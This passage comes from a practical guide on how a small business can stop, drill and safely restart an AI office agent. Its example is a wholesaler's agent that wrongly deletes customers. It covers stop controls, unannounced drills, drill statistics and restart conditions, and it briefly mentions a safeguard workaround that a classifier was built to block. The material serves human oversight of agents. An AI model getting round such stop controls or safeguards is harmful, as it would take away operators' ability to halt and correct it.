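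Most of the other 388 flights land without incident, which is part of the problem. In February 2025, a jet approached Darwin, Australia, too high and too fast. Its crew misjudged whether they could continue, but landed uneventfully. *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* (2025), from Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, warns that such outcomes reinforce bad practice. *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), from Britain's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, makes the same point and estimates that continuing an unstable approach makes a later problem, such as a hard landing, 80 to 100 times more likely.

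The rules may also be part of the problem. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, found that pilots considered the criteria unrealistic and that managers rarely followed up when crews ignored them. Crews also reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one of every ten go-arounds, so some of the 97% were probably reasonable decisions. Blajev and Curtis suspected that existing guidance might call for go-arounds when the danger was very low.

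Blajev and Curtis thought automatic alerts might be the most effective remedy, because they rely less on a busy crew's judgment. They also wanted managers to investigate every unstable landing without punishing anyone. An operator can do the same by recording each time one of its agreed warning signs appeared and nobody stopped the agent. If the wholesaler's sign of fifty deletions in an hour appears twenty times and staff act on it once, the firm should promptly find out whether the sign is wrong or staff have learned to ignore it.

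### Robotaxis and emergency responders

Sometimes the person who needs to stop a machine has no connection with the company running it. A firefighter who finds a driverless taxi blocking a street has no driver to instruct. California's Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose requirements took effect in July 2026, requires the company to staff a telephone line for emergency responders, equip each car with a voice link to a remote human operator, and direct its cars out of an area within two minutes of an official's electronic request.

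These measures depend on the company answering in time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that replies were delayed and some cars held up traffic. The automatic response can also be wrong. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the same city. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software treated the roadside as the safe place to stop and had not detected that she was under the car.

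The operator of an office agent can promise outsiders less than this law requires, but should at least check that the phone number in the agent's messages reaches someone who can stop it. Two minutes is also slow for an agent, since the wholesaler's agent would delete 30 customers in that time.

### How often people interrupt agents

The best field data on interruptions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers millions of interactions, including many with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code users approve each action by default, but they can let it act without asking.

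jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study, gives the main figures. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and people with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% to about 9% of turns, a turn being one stretch of the agent's work. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reposts the findings, explains the apparent contradiction. Experienced users tend to stop reviewing every action and step in only when they see a need.

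This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people can learn to supervise an agent without approving everything. But the study counts only interruptions, so it doesn't show how often users failed to interrupt when they should have. Users may also interrupt just to add a detail, when the agent is doing no harm. And people who completed 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

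The length of a turn also affects whether someone is watching when the agent needs to be interrupted. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, short enough for someone to keep watching, but the very longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A person who is good at interrupting short turns may not be watching during a long one. The agent may also stop by itself. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. An operator can't count on that in an emergency, because an agent following a bad rule may not be unsure enough to pause.

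Approving each step isn't obviously safer. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which users approved 97% of individual command requests. We can't tell from that figure alone whether users had read the requests.

Claude Code's users are also mostly programmers. Wang and colleagues point out that older research on supervising automation studied trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas agents now take open-ended requests from ordinary users. They also cite a long-standing finding that the better an automated system performs, the less prepared its supervisor is to take over. An office manager whose agent has worked well for six months may never have pressed the stop button, and so needs practice.

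### A drill for people who are not developers

A useful drill reproduces the conditions that make a real fault hard to handle. The Civil Aviation Authority criticizes training in which pilots practice go-arounds only from a fully prepared position, because the decision is hardest when they are not ready. In a drill for stopping an agent, the fault should be unannounced, staff should have only their written instructions, and the supplier should be unreachable.

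The wholesaler's contractor could run the drill like this:

1. Agree with the owner on a two-week period for the drill, without telling staff the day.
2. Set up a second copy of the agent with its own accounts and a copy of the customer database. Its emails go to an internal mailbox.
3. Give this agent a bad rule, such as deleting everyone who hasn't ordered in three months, and start it during ordinary work.
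4. Let staff see only what a real fault would show them, such as the usual alerts and a call from a "customer" whose account has disappeared.
5. Watch without helping. Staff may not call the supplier or ask the contractor what to do.
6. End the drill when staff believe they have stopped the agent and repaired the damage, or after an hour.

Staff need an agreed phrase that means an emergency is real, so that nobody mistakes it for part of the drill. Some drills should happen when the named person is away, because the deputy may never have opened the administrator's page. The contractor should occasionally test the live agent's controls at a quiet hour, since a switch that works on the copy may be missing or misconfigured on the live agent.

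Before the first drill, the firm should decide what to measure and what counts as a pass. In this example, the agent deletes 15 customers a minute.

| Measure | How to count it | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first wrong deletion until someone raises the alarm | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to halt | From the alarm until someone uses the stop | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
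| Actions after the stop | Later changes in the database's own history | 3 or fewer | 3 |
| Agents left running | Agents and triggers still active when staff declare success | 0 | 1, the midnight run |
| Share of effects reversed | Effects restored, divided by all effects | 95% of deletions | 98% of deletions; 80% of all effects |

The agent made 120 deletions in the eight minutes before the stop and three after it, and sent 27 emails. Staff restored the first 120 deletions but missed the last three because they had made their list when they pressed the button. They couldn't recall the emails. In total, they reversed 120 of the 150 effects, or 80%. The firm should count corrections to those emails separately, as compensation.

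The firm failed the drill under these targets, mostly for reasons it can easily fix. It could add instructions to the card to turn off the midnight trigger and to wait thirty seconds before listing the damage. Managers should first treat a bad result as a problem with the instructions or the product, because staff who expect blame will learn to prepare for drills instead of real faults.

### What a clean record proves

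Suppose the wholesaler later passes 20 drills in a row. If the true chance of failing a drill is *p*, and each drill is independent of the others, the chance of passing all *n* drills is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a firm passes 20 drills in a row, that record can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 14%. A firm that fails one drill in seven would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20. The record doesn't show that the rate is likely to be that high.

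| Drills with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

When no drill fails, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of drills, or 15% for 20 drills. One failure in 20 drills raises it to about 22%, and the firm would need 93 drills with no more than one failure to get below 5%.

At one drill a month, 59 drills would take almost five years, and the product would change many times. A small firm therefore can't establish a low failure rate by drilling its staff, but it can more easily test the technical part separately. The contractor could start a harmless task, press stop and check the database, and do this 59 times over a few days. If every attempt works, the button probably fails less than 5% of the time under those conditions. It may fail more often during a network fault or after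 an update.

Independence is a strong assumption for people as well. Twenty drills with the same manager, fault and time of day mostly show that the manager has learned that exercise. Varying all three gives a better picture, though it will probably produce more failures. For a small firm, drills are mainly useful for finding specific problems, such as a forgotten trigger, and one drill may reveal several.

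### When to repeat a drill

Drill results apply only to the product, staff and permissions that the firm tested. After a supplier's update, the contractor should at least press the stop during a harmless task and confirm that the database receives no more changes. If the update moved a control, changed the model or altered how the agent starts its work, staff should repeat the whole drill. Knight Capital's disabled trading code became dangerous partly because the firm changed the code around it in 2005 and didn't retest it.

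The firm should also repeat the drill when it gives the agent a new tool or account, when the named person or deputy changes, and after any real stop that went badly. Hosted products may change without notice, so a short technical check every month and a full drill every quarter would be a reasonable minimum for the wholesaler. An agent that only drafts summaries needs much less testing.

### Conditions for restarting the agent

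Pressure to restart an agent begins as soon as it stops, because its unfinished work piles up. The firm should write down its conditions for restarting in advance, since laws on stopping AI set almost none, as Perez found.

The return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a partial example of how to restart an agent. Anthropic had withdrawn it because of a US government order. According to Perez, Anthropic first trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block a known way around the model's safeguards, and then restored access in stages. Anthropic disputed that the problem had justified the withdrawal, but fixing that specific problem before widening access was still sensible.

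A business can apply five conditions.

**Someone understands the cause.** The contractor should test any explanation by reproducing the fault on a copy of the data and showing that the fix prevents it. For the wholesaler, the old twelve-month rule should select the 300 seasonal customers, and the new rule should select none of them.

**The agent has less access than before.** Even a correct diagnosis may be incomplete. The wholesaler could let the agent mark duplicates and old customers but not delete them, then restore its permission to delete after two weeks of good results. If the contractor can't find the cause, the agent should stay in this restricted role or stay off. An operator who simply switches an account back on takes the same kind of risk as the pilots of flight 302, who restored power to a system while its faulty sensor was still connected.

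**Staff have checked the backlog.** The queue may still contain deletions that the agent chose under the old rule. Some schedulers also start every run they missed, so an agent that was off for three nights could run three times at once. Staff should clear old commands, cancel missed runs and check for accumulated emails or forms that could trigger new work. They should also remove any tasks that people completed by hand during the stop, or the agent may repeat them.

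In its first run after the repair, the agent should process a limited number of records during working hours, while someone who can stop it watches. That person should stop it once on purpose to confirm that the stop control still works.

The drill statistics also apply to this run. If the manager checks ten randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, up to 26% of the agent's decisions could still be wrong. Finding no mistakes in 59 lowers that limit to just under 5%. A sensible sequence is ten records to catch gross errors, then about sixty, then the normal workload under the usual daily limit. The manager should add a few known seasonal buyers to the sample, because a random sample may not include any.

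The named person responsible for stopping the agent should also approve its restart. A one-page record is enough. It should give the cause, the test that reproduced it, the reduced permissions, the state of the queue, the size of the first run and the result that would make the person stop the agent again. The approval should cover only the first run, and each increase in access or workload needs another decision.
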